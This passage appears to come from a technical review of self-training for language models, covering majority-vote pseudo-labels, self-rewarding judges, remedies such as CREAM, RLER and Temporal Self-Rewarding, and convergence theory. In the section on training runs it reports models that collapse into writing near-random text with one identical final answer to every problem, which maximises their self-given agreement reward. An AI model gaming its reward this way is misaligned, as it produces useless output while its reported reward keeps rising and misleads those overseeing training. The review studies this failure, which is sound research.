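Most later work on mathematics samples answers from one model, and the vote itself can then increase support for a wrong answer. Suppose that for the jacket problem the model gives the wrong answer £96 with probability 0.45, the correct answer £100 with probability 0.40, and £64 with probability 0.15. Each round, the model samples 64 answers, and training doubles the odds of the answer that wins the vote. The table shows what happens if £96 wins every round.

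| Round | £96 | £100 | £64 | Chance that £96 wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | about 64% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | over 99.9% |

£100 wins the first vote in about 31% of groups, and the rest are ties. If £100 wins, its probability rises to 0.57 and it wins the second vote about 98% of the time. The same procedure can therefore lead to either answer, and a single early vote may decide which. Once one answer is well ahead, chance almost never reverses the result. When all the samples agree, this prompt produces no more updates, and only training on other prompts can change the answer.

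### What more samples can cure

Wang and colleagues separate majority-vote errors caused by unlucky sampling from those caused by a wrong modal answer. They give an exact formula for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples. Let V be the probability that the vote goes against the model's modal answer. The pseudo-label is wrong with probability V if the modal answer is right, and with probability 1 − V if the modal answer is wrong, since the label is then right only when the vote goes against the modal answer.

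They also prove an upper limit on V. With m samples and a probability ρ that any one sample is correct,

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

V therefore falls exponentially with the number of samples, and falls faster when ρ is further from one half. The next table gives the exact probability of a wrong pseudo-label for a model that is right 60% of the time on a question and for one that is right 40% of the time.

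| Samples in the vote | Wrong label when ρ = 0.6 | Wrong label when ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |

The model's accuracy differs by only 20 percentage points between the two columns, but with 65 samples the labels are almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. The upper limit is much looser than the exact values, and for 65 samples it guarantees only that V is below 27%. Over many prompts, as the number of samples grows, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of prompts for which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and no number of samples brings it below that share. In a test with a small mathematics model on 83 competition problems, larger groups (up to 64 samples) gave steadier labels and smoother training, as the formula predicts.

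An accuracy of 0.4 is less damaging to voting when wrong answers can differ from one another. If a model gives the correct price, £100, with probability 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong prices, £100 is still the most likely answer, and taking more samples makes it more likely to win the vote. Voting therefore works on open numerical problems at accuracies where it would fail on yes-or-no questions, provided that no single wrong answer is as likely as the right one.

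The formula describes one update by a fixed model. It doesn't show whether training on wrong labels makes the model's most common answer wrong on more prompts in the next round, which an avalanche of errors requires. That depends on how much training on one prompt affects the model's answers to others, which only experiments can determine.

### Training runs that peaked and fell

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the majority-vote loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B for much longer than most earlier studies. At each training step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and received a reward for answers that matched the majority. They used three sets of problems and measured accuracy on competition problems outside the training data.

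On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as in a run trained with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the gold-label run kept improving. The fall coincided with a sudden rise in the self-given reward and in the model's distance from its starting point. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

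That answer maximises the reward because it makes every vote unanimous. This outcome is more extreme than the one in the jacket table, where the model settles on a separate answer for each prompt.

The timing suggests that errors spread from some problems to others through the model's shared parameters. At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so at the peak the model had seen only about half the problems. It had seen none of them twice, so repeated votes on the same problem could not have reinforced a wrong answer to it.

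Accuracy did not fall when Shafayat and colleagues used a smaller dataset, training and testing on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024, even though the model's sampled answers to each problem became nearly unanimous. They conjecture that the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, after which the updates stopped. In a large dataset, there are still problems on which the samples disagree, so training continues to reward agreement, and the model can get that reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

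Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, where they trained several models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Under self-given rewards, accuracy often improved early and then dropped steeply. As it dropped, the models gave fewer different final answers in each batch, until they gave the same answer to every problem across whole batches.

Training on a small dataset does not protect a model whose initial answers are mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost all its initial pseudo-labels were wrong. The model still became more certain as it trained, with the share of samples that agreed with the majority answer rising steadily toward 100%. Accuracy fell to zero, but the loss was small because the model had solved only 0.8% of the problems before training.

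The same model's accuracy fell much further on 1,351 mathematics questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, from 39.5% to 10.9% under majority-vote training. These questions have up to ten options, so the final score is about what a model would get by choosing the same letter every time.

### Are wrong labels the cause?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this by removing the wrong labels. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO, using either gold labels, majority-vote labels, or majority-vote labels without the wrong ones. With all the majority-vote labels, performance rose at first and then fell sharply. Label accuracy had already been falling before the sharp drop, as the avalanche account predicts. When the researchers masked the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

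Masking wrong labels requires the answer key, so it can test whether they cause a collapse but can't serve as a remedy where gold labels are missing. The test is also confounded because the vote goes wrong mostly on hard problems. Masking therefore leaves an easier set of problems, which may itself delay a collapse.

An experiment by Shafayat and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They had the original model vote once on every problem and used the stored results as labels throughout training. These labels contained all the mistakes of the first vote, and the problems were as hard as before, but training was much more stable and accuracy was comparable to that of the ordinary loop at its best. Wrong labels alone were therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The collapse also required the model to produce new labels as it changed, so that each deterioration could affect the next set.

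Some wrong labels do more harm than others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures a label's harm by comparing the advantages GRPO calculates from it with those it would calculate from the gold label. If five of eight samples give £96 and three give the correct answer, £100, the wrong majority vote reverses every advantage, so training pushes the model directly away from the right answer. If the other three give £64 instead, all eight samples are wrong and the gold label would produce no update, so the distance between the two sets of advantages is half as large as in the first case. In the experiments, correcting the labels with the largest distances gave the biggest gains. When the researchers corrected labels chosen at random or by other criteria, training still collapsed.

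Ye and colleagues explain the collapse differently. They argue that it happens because the vote sets the reward and also lets training raise the probability of the winning answer's tokens. The model can then increase its reward by repeating a popular answer without changing its reasoning. Their method, OM-GRPO, still bases the reward on agreement among the samples, but excludes the final answer's tokens from the updates. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the answer's share of the samples. Training remained stable on all three models they tested.

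If errors in self-given labels inevitably compounded, this method should have failed too, because it has no source of correct answers. Its success suggests that how a wrong label changes the model matters, as well as how many labels are wrong. However, the comparison with ordinary voting does not separate the effects of the two changes, and a method that was stable over these runs could still decline slowly over longer ones. The two explanations are also compatible, because blocking a shortcut through the answer tokens would reduce *a*.

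### How much of the gain survives

People who are more optimistic about self-training can accept these results and still point to the gains before the peak. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the best version of the model from each of the three training sets scored about twice as high as the original on outside problems. With the two easier sets, it matched a model trained with gold labels. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of the score that gold labels eventually gave, or roughly 60% of the improvement.

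The simplest way to keep this gain is to stop training early, near the peak. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used their gold labels to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step, so a small labelled sample from one source was enough. Ye and colleagues also used a labelled validation set to choose the best checkpoint of the majority-vote runs. Averaged over nine benchmarks, those checkpoints kept 75% to 83% of the improvement from gold labels, depending on the model.

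Early stopping limits the damage but does not remove its cause. It also requires some gold labels to identify when performance peaks, because the self-given reward keeps rising afterward. Stopping at that peak also rules out the continuing improvement that makes self-training attractive.

Another remedy is abstention, or skipping prompts where the majority is weak. In the jacket example, a rule requiring 75% agreement would almost never accept £96 while its probability was 0.45, so the wrong answer would be unlikely to get its first reward. Shafayat and colleagues tried a version of this on DAPO. They trained only on the third of the problems where the original model's samples agreed most, which can be selected without gold labels. The model kept improving over three passes through the data and reached accuracy comparable to training on the whole set with gold labels.

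Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, makes smaller updates for weak majorities instead of skipping them, and replays earlier unanimous answers when a later vote contradicts them. In tests of five models on six benchmarks, it matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 cases. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%.

Neither approach helps when a strong majority is wrong. PC-Dr.DPO collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same small model, as did all three methods compared with it. Even when abstention works, it removes the prompts from which the model has most to learn. A fixed threshold can also become less protective over time. If training on easy prompts makes the model's answers more uniform in general, weak wrong majorities may grow until they pass the threshold.

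Of the 30 runs in which Wang and colleagues used ordinary majority voting, 23 ended above their starting accuracy, four ended below it and three collapsed. The two models that started out strongest in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, improved on all six benchmarks. All the collapses and losses occurred in the other three models, as one would expect if how often a model's most common answer is wrong at the start determines the outcome.

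These runs favoured the loop in one respect, because each model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of at most 1,351 questions and was tested on those same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also already good at mathematics, and it still collapsed on the larger and harder DAPO set. Some errors spread even in runs that improved overall. After Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on 500 problems from MATH, it solved some that its first majority vote had got wrong, but it failed about 10% of those the vote had got right, even though the loop had started with the correct labels for them.

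## The case that a model's scores for its own answers drift

When a model scores or ranks its own cover letters, several different letters may be equally good. Its judgements can then do damage without accepting a false statement as true. The model may rank two good letters arbitrarily, or it may score letters higher for a feature such as length. Since the same model grades the responses to every prompt, such a preference affects all of them.

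The judge also changes from round to round, because it shares its parameters with the model it trains. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to a letter for each extra paragraph, so that training on its rankings makes the letters longer. By the next round, the same training could have strengthened this bias to 0.3 points per paragraph or weakened it to 0.1. A score of 4 out of 5 may therefore mean something different in the third round than in the first, and researchers can't detect the change from the scores alone.

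### Rankings forced on near-equal answers

DPO trains on pairs with a winner and a loser, even if the two answers are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argued that this makes a model overconfident in arbitrary preferences, and that the resulting bias accumulates over rounds. They worked with models of about seven billion parameters, which judged poorly when given a written grading prompt. Performance fell in the first round of training on such grades. The researchers therefore used the reward that DPO implies, without the factor β:

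reward(y) = log π_t(y) − log π_0(y)

Here π_t(y) and π_0(y) are the probabilities that the current and original models give to answer y. An answer scores well if training so far has made it more likely, so the rule favours the answers that earlier rounds favoured, right or wrong. Exact ties almost never occur, and nearly every prompt produces a training pair.

Wang, He and colleagues proved that a loop that alternates between labelling and training in this way converges, because neither step can raise the loss. But the loss measures how well the model fits its own labels, so it can fall steadily while the labels get worse.

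Their remedy, CREAM, uses the previous version of the model as a second judge. The model writes five answers to each prompt, which form ten pairs, and both versions rank them. C is the share of pairs that the two versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss becomes

loss = C · DPO(best over worst) + (1 − C) · DPO(worst over best)

With C at 0.9, training widens the gap between the two answers until the model implicitly gives the better one a 90% chance of winning. Ordinary DPO corresponds to C = 1 and has no such stopping point. With C at 0.5, training pushes the model to give each answer an equal chance of winning.

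The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples and then ran the loop on prompts without answers. The table shows Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests of science, social common sense and school mathematics.

| Rounds of self-rewarding | Without CREAM | With CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
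| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

After the first round, the ordinary loop lost more accuracy in each round than in the one before, as one would expect if each wrong judgement led to more than one in the next round. An experiment that stopped after two rounds would have shown almost no decline. The weaker Llama-2 fell faster, from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM brought it to 50.5%. With scores from an external reward model that also had access to the correct answers, Llama-2 reached 59.4%. CREAM therefore prevented the decline but produced little of the improvement that accurate scores made possible.

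Successive versions of Llama-3 also ranked answers inconsistently. In the ordinary loop, rankings from neighbouring versions agreed on only 39% and then 46% of pairs, while two random rankings agree on half on average. The rankings had the same best and worst answers for 3% and then 12% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance. With CREAM, agreement on pairs was 73% and then 92%.

It is less clear how much of CREAM's benefit comes from measuring this agreement. When the researchers replaced C with a fixed value chosen by trial, Llama-2 still reached 50.0% after two rounds, so softer labels alone provided nearly all the protection. Llama-3 reached only 81.3%, compared with 83.4% with the measured value. The researchers also report two different averages, 0.73 and 0.39, for C between the first and second versions under CREAM. If the lower one is correct, the loss gave more weight to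 the reversed ranking than to the model's own, and better labels are unlikely to explain the gain in that round.

Like SECToR's consistency checks, CREAM misses errors that both versions of the model share. If both overrate long answers, C stays close to 1 and training pushes the model toward longer answers at nearly full strength. Since the questions in all five tests have right answers, the accuracy figures are weak evidence about open-ended writing.

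### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

Even a judge that ranks accurately may run out of useful pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, traced this problem to the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each change to the parameters:

gradient = −β · (1 − σ(r)) · [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

Here r is β times the gap between the two log-ratios, and 1 − σ(r) is the pair's weight. The bracketed term is the direction that makes w more likely and l less likely. The researchers proved that the size of this term is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the update shrinks toward zero if the representations converge.

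One study trained Llama3.1-8B for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and found signs that its chosen and rejected answers were becoming more alike. When GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, graded the answers, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of answer also became more similar. The researchers suggest that training improves the worst answers along with the best and makes all the answers less varied.

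They describe the outcome as a collapse of training. However, a gradient of zero leaves the model unchanged, so this mechanism alone would make the loop stall rather than decline. The loop didn't stall within four rounds either. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after the next three.

A small gap in quality between two answers does more harm when the judge is noisy. Suppose the true gap is 0.9 points, and the judge's error in comparing the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge then picks the wrong winner about 4% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 points, it picks the wrong winner about 42% of the time, and the loop trains on many wrong preference labels, which is the problem that CREAM addresses. Pairs that the model represents similarly also carry a greater risk of likelihood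 displacement.

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the chosen and rejected answers distinct by taking them from different versions of the model. In each iteration, the current model and the original model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all 14. The chosen answer is the current model's highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the 14. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. The best of these replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the resulting pairs.

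Each iteration of the researchers' method includes two training runs, so they compared two iterations of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rate for each method's best iteration, judged by GPT-4o and adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before self-rewarding | Ordinary self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
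| Llama3.1-8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

Most of the extra gain comes from the rejected answers. Without the future model, Llama3.1-8B reached 25.7% after four iterations. These results support the view that contrast between the answers matters, but they don't test whether the judge deteriorates, since the current model still does all the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that their method would stop working if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement.

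### Excess reward for confident mistakes

Measuring errors in a reward directly requires knowing the correct answers, so Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with mathematics in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They trained with GRPO and tracked the errors over training steps rather than separate rounds. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026.

They compare the reward r that training uses for an answer with two others: r*, the reward of 0 or 1 that a gold label would give, and r̃, the reward the model would give based on its own samples alone. Averaging over all the answers to a prompt, they define

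noise = average of |r − r*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

A third measure tracks whether wrong rewards are mainly too high or too low, after adjusting for how many answers are right.

When a model's own vote sets the reward, r equals r̃ and coupling is 1, the maximum. In the jacket problem, suppose four of eight answers are the wrong price £96, three are the correct £100 and one is £64. A majority vote gives the wrong reward to all seven answers at £96 or £100, so the noise is 0.875. A softer rule rewards each answer with its share of the sample, which is 0.5 for £96, and lowers the noise to 0.5. If six answers are later £96 and two are £100, the noise is 1 under the vote and 0.75 under the softer rule. Under both rules, the noise grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

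Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones. Under majority voting on a set of arithmetic problems, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting every reward that was too low raised it to 74.8%. Correcting only 30% of the rewards that were too high raised it to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. The difference may have arisen because more rewards were too high than too low, but rewards that were too high also did more harm in a separate experiment that held the total noise constant. The researchers explain that a reward that is too low weakens the push toward the right answer, while one that is too high creates a push toward a wrong answer.

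Their remedy, RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), uses two or more models with the same starting parameters, each of which trains on different prompts. The models pool their samples, and each answer receives

reward = (1 − α) · share + α · vote

where share is the answer's share of the pool, vote is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the others, and α is the models' joint confidence in the most common answer. When α is low, training also uses fewer samples of that answer. After training, the researchers merge the models into one.

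The next table compares the average accuracy, in percent, of RLER with that of other rewards, using two models. In the self-judge column, the model being trained grades its own answers.

| Model and test | Before training | Self-judge | Majority vote | RLER | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
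| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 69.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

Self-judging made both models worse at competition mathematics but improved their results on the other tests. It did worse than majority voting in every comparison. The judge's rewards tracked the model's confidence less closely overall, but they could still track it closely on wrong answers, where independence matters most. After self-judging, at least one of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's eight answers was right on 22.5% of the competition problems, down from 54.8% before training. After RLER, the figure was 52.8%.

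As with CREAM, part of the benefit comes from placing less trust in uncertain labels. With the softened reward but no second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 36.0%, which is two-thirds of the full method's gain over majority voting. On arithmetic, where the full method used four models, the ensemble contributed more. Softening alone raised accuracy from 57.4% to 63.2%, a vote across the ensemble alone raised it to 67.6%, and combining everything raised it to 71.5%.

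RLER can't be applied directly to a cover letter, because it requires checking whether two answers are the same. Models that start from identical parameters may also make the same confident mistakes, and pooling their samples doesn't remove those.

### Over-training, length and self-preference

Answers can drift even if the judge never changes. In Constitutional AI, the reward model learned from a language model's comparisons of answers. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it then stayed fixed while the language model trained on its scores. Bai and colleagues still found that the language model could over-train, becoming too harsh in response to harmful requests or adding the same reassuring phrases to most of its replies. When the comparing model reasoned step by step before choosing, Bai and colleagues kept its preference probabilities between 40% and 60%, because more confident labels led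 to more extreme answers. CREAM and RLER later used a similar kind of softening.

Drift is easiest to observe in the length of answers. In the original self-rewarding experiment, answers more than doubled in length over three iterations. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, four iterations of ordinary self-rewarding raised Llama3.1-8B's average answer length on AlpacaEval from 1,324 to 1,882, and two iterations of the temporal method raised it to 2,063. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, ordinary self-rewarding reduced answer length from 652 to 613, so the growth depends on the kind of prompt.

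Longer answers seem to explain only a small part of the higher scores. Over the four ordinary rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 13.7 percentage points, or 11.2 after adjusting for length.

Answers could keep getting longer even if the judge's bias toward length stayed constant, because each round of training can act on that bias again. In Temporal Self-Rewarding, the original model's shorter answers often serve as the rejected examples, so the pairs could teach the model to write longer answers even if the judge were unbiased. To separate these causes from a growing bias, researchers could have every version of the judge grade the same set of answers and check whether the bonus for length increases.

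Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's text above equally good text from elsewhere. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, all the candidates come from the same model, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. The bonus matters more when the candidates come from different versions of the model, as in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the current model compares its own answers with those of the original and future models. CREAM's probability-based reward has a related bias, because it gives the highest scores to the answers that earlier training made more likely.

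### Evidence that judging can improve

The strongest evidence that drift is not inevitable comes from the original self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which the model agreed more often with human rankings after each round. Over the two rounds, the rank correlation between its scores and the human rankings rose from 0.279 to 0.349. Other measures improved less. The share of answers with a perfect score that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. Few of the training pairs resembled grading, so the researchers suggest that the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general.

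This test compares the judge with human judgments, which makes it more convincing than a comparison with another model's judgments. But people also wrote the answers in the test, while in the loop the judge grades the model's own answers, which may become longer and more alike with each round. The judge could get better at grading human writing while developing a bias in grading its own. The test set was also small, at 541 examples, so chance may account for part of the three-point rise in pairwise agreement. The loop was not entirely self-contained either, because the researchers used another model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions during training and decide when to stop.

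Temporal Self-Rewarding also provides indirect evidence against severe deterioration of the self-judge. When AutoJ, a separate judge model, replaced the self-judge, its six-billion-parameter version gave similar results. If the self-judge had deteriorated badly within four rounds, one might expect an outside judge to do clearly better. The 13-billion-parameter version did, but it may have been a better judge from the start. Under ordinary self-rewarding, scores on tests with known answers also improved slightly, from 53.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 50.5% to 51.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Over the same four rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate more than tripled.

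Evaluation by another model gives such findings only limited support. An evaluator that stays the same in every round can show that a model's scores for its own answers are rising while the answers aren't improving by the evaluator's standard. But it can't detect a fault it shares with the judge. If both overrate long answers, both sets of scores rise as answers get longer. Yuan and colleagues warned that using one language model for rewards and another for evaluation might need deeper analysis than they had given it. The two roles were even less separate in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, where GPT-4o helped select the grading examples used to train the judge and also evaluated the results.

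Win rate measures how well a model writes and is only weak evidence of how well it judges. A model's answers can improve while its rankings become less accurate, provided the rankings are still right often enough. A direct test would have successive versions of the judge rank the same pairs of recent model-written answers, then compare their rankings with those of people who don't know which version wrote which answer.

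## The case that the loop settles

A self-training loop may also stop changing, in which case mistakes need not multiply even if nobody corrects them. The strongest argument for this outcome is a mathematical one in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examines why self-rewarding models improve steadily instead of collapsing. The paper proves an upper limit on how often a model remains unsure of its own answers after many rounds, and concludes that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially.

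### A reward for confidence

In their version of the loop, the reward for an answer y in round t is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

An answer with probability 0.40 has a reward of −0.92, and one with probability 0.25 has a reward of −1.39. The loop uses no written judgements or gold labels. In each round, the model writes n pairs of answers, and a variant of DPO trains it to widen the gap between the more probable and less probable answer in each pair.

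Fu and colleagues measure how unsure a model is by its policy condition number, κ ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a model that chooses actions):

κ_t = average over prompts of 1/π_t(modal answer)

κ is 1 for a model that is always certain and 2.5 for a model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.40 on every prompt. In this theory an answer is a complete text, so κ can be very large. If the most likely next token never has a probability above 0.9, κ is at least 37,600 for texts of 100 tokens.

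They first proved that one round may not be enough. There are difficult cases in which, whatever the algorithm,

share of prompts with π_1(modal answer) ≤ ½ ≳ √(κ_0 · log|Π| / n)

where κ_0 belongs to the starting model, |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from, and the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. In these cases, most prompts carry no useful information and the rest favour one answer only slightly. If κ_0·log|Π| is about as large as n, a fixed share of prompts stays below the threshold.

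The threshold is one half because of greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next token. If one complete text has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it. Otherwise it may not. Suppose two answers that begin with "It" have probability 0.3 each, and one that begins with "The" has 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "It" and misses the most probable answer. However, failure in this theorem means only a lack of confidence, so a model that gives the wrong jacket price, £96, with probability 0.9 counts as a success.

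### The guarantee over many rounds

The main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure after T rounds:

share with π_T(modal answer) ≤ 1 − δ ≲ (1/(γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here δ is the amount of doubt that counts as being unsure. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Realizability: the set of models that training can reach includes the exact solution to the training objective.
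- Minimum confidence: the modal answer has a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round, and c is above zero.
- Positive margin: the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the modal answer and the runner-up never falls below γ, which is also above zero.

Only the second term in the brackets depends on κ_0, and it shrinks with every round. With n at 10,000 and c at 0.1, each extra round divides it by about 5.7. Fu and colleagues conclude that a few rounds remove the effect of a poor start. The remaining error halves whenever the number of samples per round quadruples.

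The definition of c weakens this conclusion. Because c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, κ_0 can't exceed 1/c. So the second term is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor start also makes c small, which permanently raises the first term.

The proof that κ settles has a similar weakness, because it assumes a tighter upper bound on κ than the one it derives. It shows that the successive upper bounds on κ form a contraction, meaning they move closer to a fixed point at every step. But that fixed point is above 1 + 1/c, while the assumption of minimum confidence already keeps κ at or below 1/c.

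Realizability matters most for the dispute about compounding errors. It implies that one set of parameters can make the model more confident on every prompt at once, so learning from one prompt need not damage its answers to another. Such damage can push *a* above 1 in the earlier recursion for error over rounds. Fu and colleagues also derived a version of the theorem for a simple class of models whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They acknowledge that extending it to Transformers, the architecture of modern language models, is an open problem.

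### The jacket problem under this update

An idealised version of the loop gives a more direct reason to expect it to settle. Suppose that each round finds the exact optimum of the objective that Fu and colleagues state:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) · KL(π, π_t)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model π has moved from the current one, and a larger β permits a larger move. The optimum multiplies each old probability by e^(β·reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the reward is log π_t, that factor equals π_t^β, so

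π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y)^(1+β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. Each round thus raises the probabilities to the power 1 + β, and T rounds raise the original ones to the power (1 + β)^T.

The table applies this update with β = 0.5 to a version of the jacket problem in which the most probable answer is wrong.

| Round | £96 (wrong) | £100 (right) | £64 (wrong) | κ | Entropy in bits |
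|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.214 | 2.31 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.479 | 0.355 | 0.166 | 2.09 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.346 | 0.111 | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | under 0.0001 | 1.0005 | 0.006 |

The loop settles on the wrong price, but it succeeds by the theorem's standard because κ approaches 1 and almost no uncertainty remains. The right price gains a little probability in the first two rounds, because £64 loses probability to both other answers, so an early accuracy test would show a small improvement.

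The proof uses a stronger update than the one in the table. In the proof, β multiplies the KL penalty instead of dividing it, so the exponent is 1 + 1/β. The theorem requires β to be no larger than about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 samples. At that value the exponent is 101, and one round would raise the odds of £96 over £100 from 1.14 to about 720,000.

The same process can greatly improve a model whose most probable answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on each of 100 prompts. The most probable answer is right on 70 prompts, and the second most probable is right on the other 30. The chance that a single sampled answer is right rises from 38.5% to 58% after five rounds and 70% after ten, where it stays. The error rate therefore falls from 61.5% and settles at 30%, the share of prompts on which the original model's most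 probable answer was wrong. Anyone who could identify the original model's most probable answers would have had the same 70% accuracy without any training, so the loop only makes those answers easier to obtain.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) developed the theory of sharpening that Fu and colleagues extended to many rounds. It starts from the premise that self-improvement cannot add information to the model. The hope is that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so that training can bring out knowledge that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. When the reward is the model's own probability, however, the model judges answers by the same probabilities it uses to produce them.

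Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The model first becomes consistent with itself by rewarding its own confident outputs, and they argue that efficient learning begins only after that. But the reward in the later rounds is still the model's own probability, so nothing in the theorem links the final answers to the truth.

They also argue that their theory matches published experiments, in which performance rises quickly and then levels off. The best-known of these, the original self-rewarding experiment, supports the theory only weakly, because the win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first self-rewarding round and almost as much, 5.1 points, in the second. The CREAM tests, which used a related reward, fit even less well. Without CREAM, Llama-3 lost accuracy after the first round, and its successive versions often ranked answers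 in opposite orders. The idealised update never reorders answers, so something it leaves out, such as sampling noise or interference between prompts, must have caused the reversals.

### Does all self-training sharpen?

Training a model on its own outputs does not in itself make it more confident. If the jacket model trains once on a large, unfiltered sample of its answers, 40% of them are £96, 35% are £100 and 25% are £64. The model already assigns these probabilities, so on average training leaves them unchanged. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) calls self-training neutral in expectation for this reason, and attributes the sharpening seen in practice to two common departures from this idealized case.

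Training on the same outputs twice sharpens the model, and so does top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. In these experiments, it kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a single token already has that much, the model always chooses it. This happens more often as the model sharpens, so truncation reinforces itself. Training on each output only once slowed the sharpening more than sampling from the full distribution did, and doing both kept entropy flat.

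A loop can therefore settle without becoming more certain, but then nothing in it makes the model more accurate either. Filters and rewards are designed to break the neutrality. *A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) analyses loops in which a verified reward selects the outputs. A better model gets more of its outputs accepted, which gives it more data for the next round. This feedback supports continued improvement and also explains why the gains eventually level off. That plateau differs from the one in the jacket example because the accepted outputs have passed a check.

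### Convergence to the first majority

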